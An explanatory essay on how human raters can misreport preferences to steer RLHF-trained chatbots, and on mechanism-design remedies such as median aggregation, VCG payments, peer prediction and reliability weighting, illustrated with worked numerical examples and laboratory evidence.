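Raters who compare chatbot answers can exaggerate their preferences even though they never state a weight directly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each compare pairs of answers. Every answer has known features, such as politeness, and its reward to a rater is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Raters choose by the standard RLHF formula, so an algorithm can estimate their weights from their choices. If one answer is a unit more polite than the other and otherwise the same, a rater with a politeness weight of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and one with a weight of 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. A rater can therefore fake a stronger preference for politeness by picking the more polite answer more consistently.

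The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across raters. The algorithm is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the others report,

expected reward from reporting one's true weights ≥ expected reward from reporting any other weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues use small examples to show that two existing methods for pooling diverse preferences fail this test. In one example, the first rater cares only about one feature, say politeness, and the second rater only about another, say detail. Model A scores 0.5 on both, while model B scores 0.75 on politeness and 0 on detail.

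| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater claims to dislike detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater has no opinion about detail, but by claiming a weight of −1 on it, they switch the choice to model B and raise their own reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Nearly the same lie works against a method that protects the worst-off rater, because it makes the liar appear to be the worst off.

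The damage can be far greater. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a football club. Model A scores 0.99 on accuracy and never mentions the club. Model B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on football mentions, and 1.0 on bullet points, which no rater cares about. Honest reports give model A a total of 9.9 and model B a total of 0.01. If the algorithm accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh rater can claim a weight of 10 on bullet points. Model B then wins with an apparent total of 10, and the raters' actual total benefit falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

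Kleine Buening and colleagues use this structure to prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost as bad as possible. The proof works only because the honest raters use a small part of the permitted scale, so one rater at the maximum counts for as much as all of them together. With a cap of 1, the same lie would fail by a wide margin. The strategic rater also has to know which models are available and roughly what everyone else wants.

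### The cost of making lies useless

A strategyproof algorithm, under which raters can't gain by misreporting, might serve them poorly overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such algorithm can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters, however much data it has.

Their proof treats the possible models as candidates in an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, a rule that can elect at least three candidates and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite. If the rule can use chance, it must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

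Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favorite model, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 99 in total. A dictator would pick their own favorite, for a total of about 1, even if the dictator is chosen at random. Rules that can only choose between two models will usually miss the shared second choice if there are many models.

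This worst case applies to rules that must handle every possible ranking of the models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that two methods keep raters from gaining by misreporting when everyone judges answers by the same features and the model settles many separate questions. One method lets raters vote on each question, and the other answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. In theory, the random method can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. But it lost only a limited share in four collections of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

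Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without tracking who gave them, can be strategyproof. The finished model then behaves like a randomly chosen rater on each question, so raters can't gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. This holds only if raters always pick the answer they prefer, the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, and the model chooses between answers with the probabilities given by the reward formula. Real raters are less consistent, so a rater who fakes consistency can still gain influence.

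A model that always gave its highest-scoring answer wouldn't meet the last condition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is more pessimistic about standard pooling, which it compares to a Borda count. In a Borda count, candidates earn a point for every rival a voter ranks below them, so voters can help their favorite by ranking its closest rival last.

### A median of estimated tastes

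Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy adds the assumption that the developer can set each feature independently to any level in its range. The best model then has each feature at its maximum if the feature's pooled weight is positive and at its minimum if the weight is negative. If the pooled weight is the median, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

A rater who likes politeness has no reason to lie in a vote decided by the median. If the median is positive, the rater has what they want. If it is negative, most raters dislike politeness, and exaggerating won't change the median.

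The algorithm has to estimate the raters' weights, so it allows for error:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. It takes the median for each feature, for every combination of plausible values.
3. It scores each possible model by the least favorable of these medians and picks the model with the best score.

With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

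gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ is larger if a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models that might result, and κ* measures the same thing for the best model only. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. But the last term grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

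The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof because an estimate can have the wrong sign. Someone who mildly likes politeness may exaggerate to avoid being recorded as disliking it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't harm the result, but the strength of a reported preference is still unreliable.

If opinions are balanced around the average, the median of the raters' weights approaches the average as more raters join, and the first term in the loss shrinks. The term is supposed to shrink even though the paper doesn't assume this balance. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 love them, with a weight of 0.9. On a scale from −1 (as few jokes as possible) to 1 (as many as possible), the best model is at 1 and gives raters 0.3 on average. The median weight is −0.1, so the algorithm picks −1, which gives them −0.3 on average.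 Adding thousands more raters with the same mix of opinions wouldn't change these results.

### Features that compete

The assumption that features are independent is strong, since a chatbot can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, show how competition between goals undermines the median. If three people want to divide 100 units between three projects as (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the median for every project is 50, so the medians add up to 150 instead of 100.

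An obvious repair is to scale the medians so that they add up to 100, but this lets people gain by lying again. In another of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, five people have these ideal divisions:

| Person | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 after scaling. If the first person instead reports (35, 35, 30), the medians are 10, 10 and 30, and scaling doubles them to 20, 20 and 60. By claiming to want less for the third project, that person gets more for the first two and ends up with exactly the split they wanted.

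### Payments, peer scoring and limits on influence

A developer can also charge people for the effect of their reports on others. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the amount by which their participation lowers everyone else's reward. In the example with two models, an honest first rater gets 0.5 and pays nothing, because the second rater would have chosen model A anyway. If the first rater lies and gets model B, the second rater's reward falls from 0.5 to 0. The first rater then pays 0.5 out of a reward of 0.75 and keeps only 0.25.

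*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports tests in which simulated groups pulled a small language model, Llama 2 7B, toward different goals, such as harmlessness and humor. Groups could gain by misreporting their preferences, but honest reporting gave them the best result once the researchers added payments. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which uses payments to encourage honesty, usually requires people to report exact values. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts it to work with comparisons between options.

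These schemes assume that raters can put a money value on changes in the model's behavior, and that the developer can charge them. A company could deduct money from an annotator's pay, but it could hardly charge a user for pressing thumbs-down. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that most of the schemes also cover only a single round of feedback. Someone who rates answers every week can plan ahead.

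Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their choices with other raters' choices, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. In a simple version, a rater earns 1 cent for agreeing with a peer about the same pair of answers and loses 1 cent for matching the peer's choice on an unrelated pair. If careful raters agree 80 percent of the time on the same pair and 50 percent of the time on unrelated ones, they earn 30 cents per 100 pairs. Someone who always picks the first answer matches equally often in both cases and earns nothing.

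*Carrot and Stick* (2024) extends peer prediction to comparisons, assuming that people who prefer A to B and B to C tend to prefer A to C. Many versions of peer prediction also assume that raters start with the same beliefs about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large, diverse pool of raters can compensate when it doesn't hold. Raters' incentives also depend on how the developer turns scores into money. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) notes that giving honesty the best average score isn't enough if, for example, only scores above a threshold earn a bonus. It proposes a rule for yes-or-no answers under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold.

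Peer scoring has two weaknesses against the raters discussed here. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always agree when they rate the same pair, and in the simple version they earn 50 cents per 100 pairs, more than careful raters do. The method also assumes that raters care about their score and not about the model, so a rater who would give up 30 cents to change how a chatbot talks about politics has no reason to be honest.

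The developer can instead limit the influence of raters who prove unreliable. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters state the probability that one answer is better, and the system later learns which answer customers preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer answer A. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, so a rater who exaggerates loses future influence. Hao and Duan prove that raters do best by reporting honestly in this model. They also find that taking the median of the reports does not make raters truthful, because each rater wants their own report to be the one used, so they all move toward the number they expect to be the median.

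This approach assumes that there is a right answer and that raters want influence for its own sake. A rater whose tastes differ from most customers' would lose influence even if they reported those tastes honestly. The method therefore suits forecasts better than disagreements about values.

Anonymous users are harder to manage, because a developer can't give them contracts or test questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the worse one. This should catch careless clicking, but it would also penalize people with unusual tastes. Someone who misreports on only one topic could still keep full weight.

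### How often raters do this

The theorems prove that raters could gain by misreporting, but not that raters actually misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic once they understand the pooling rule, but supports this with a proof about their incentives. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show by simulation that strategic votes can distort public chatbot rankings. They also mention documented strategic voting in Kiribati's Borda elections, but they don't measure how often chatbot raters vote strategically.

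Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment is the best direct comparison of averages and medians here. In it, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units between three projects. Each person had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. When the researchers averaged the proposals, people tended to propose extreme divisions if they could easily see that this would earn them more. Under the scaled median, honest proposals were more common and welfare was significantly higher. No participant found the kind of profitable lie available to the first person in the table above.

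But people often misreported under the median too, especially when their own proposal couldn't change the result. Only 39 of 288 group decisions under the median matched what full honesty would have produced, compared with none of 288 under the average. A strategyproof rule like the median ensures that nobody gains by lying, but it doesn't give people a reason to be accurate when their report makes no difference.

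These participants knew the pooling rule, had clear goals and each supplied a fifth of the votes. Annotators usually have none of these advantages. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for bad labels, that unmonitored annotators answer at random to save effort. If raters see the same pair twice, careless ones should often contradict themselves, while those who exaggerate should be unusually consistent. However, people with strong, sincere opinions should be unusually consistent too.

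A developer could measure steering directly by telling a random half of the raters that it will average their scores and the other half that it will use the median. Raters who want to please the client or look good have the same reason to do so in both groups. So if people with unusual views give more extreme scores only when they expect an average, they are probably trying to pull the model their way.

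Ordinary annotators probably steer a model less than the laboratory groups did, because most have too little stake or influence to bother misreporting. If one of 1,000 raters reports 1.0 instead of 0.9, the average moves by 0.0001, and a paid annotator may never use the model.

But misreporting takes a rater almost no effort, so even a small or imagined benefit may be enough to motivate it. Players in the ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would meet, and the dictators who supplied 1 percent of the training data behaved more selfishly. Influence is also uneven. If only five of the 1,000 raters see questions about a disputed border, each has a fifth of the influence on that topic. Raters can also organize, as TikTok users already do to change one another's feeds. If 100 of the 1,000 raters agree to report 1.0 instead of 0.5, they move the average by 0.05, more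 than the third rater did in a group of three.
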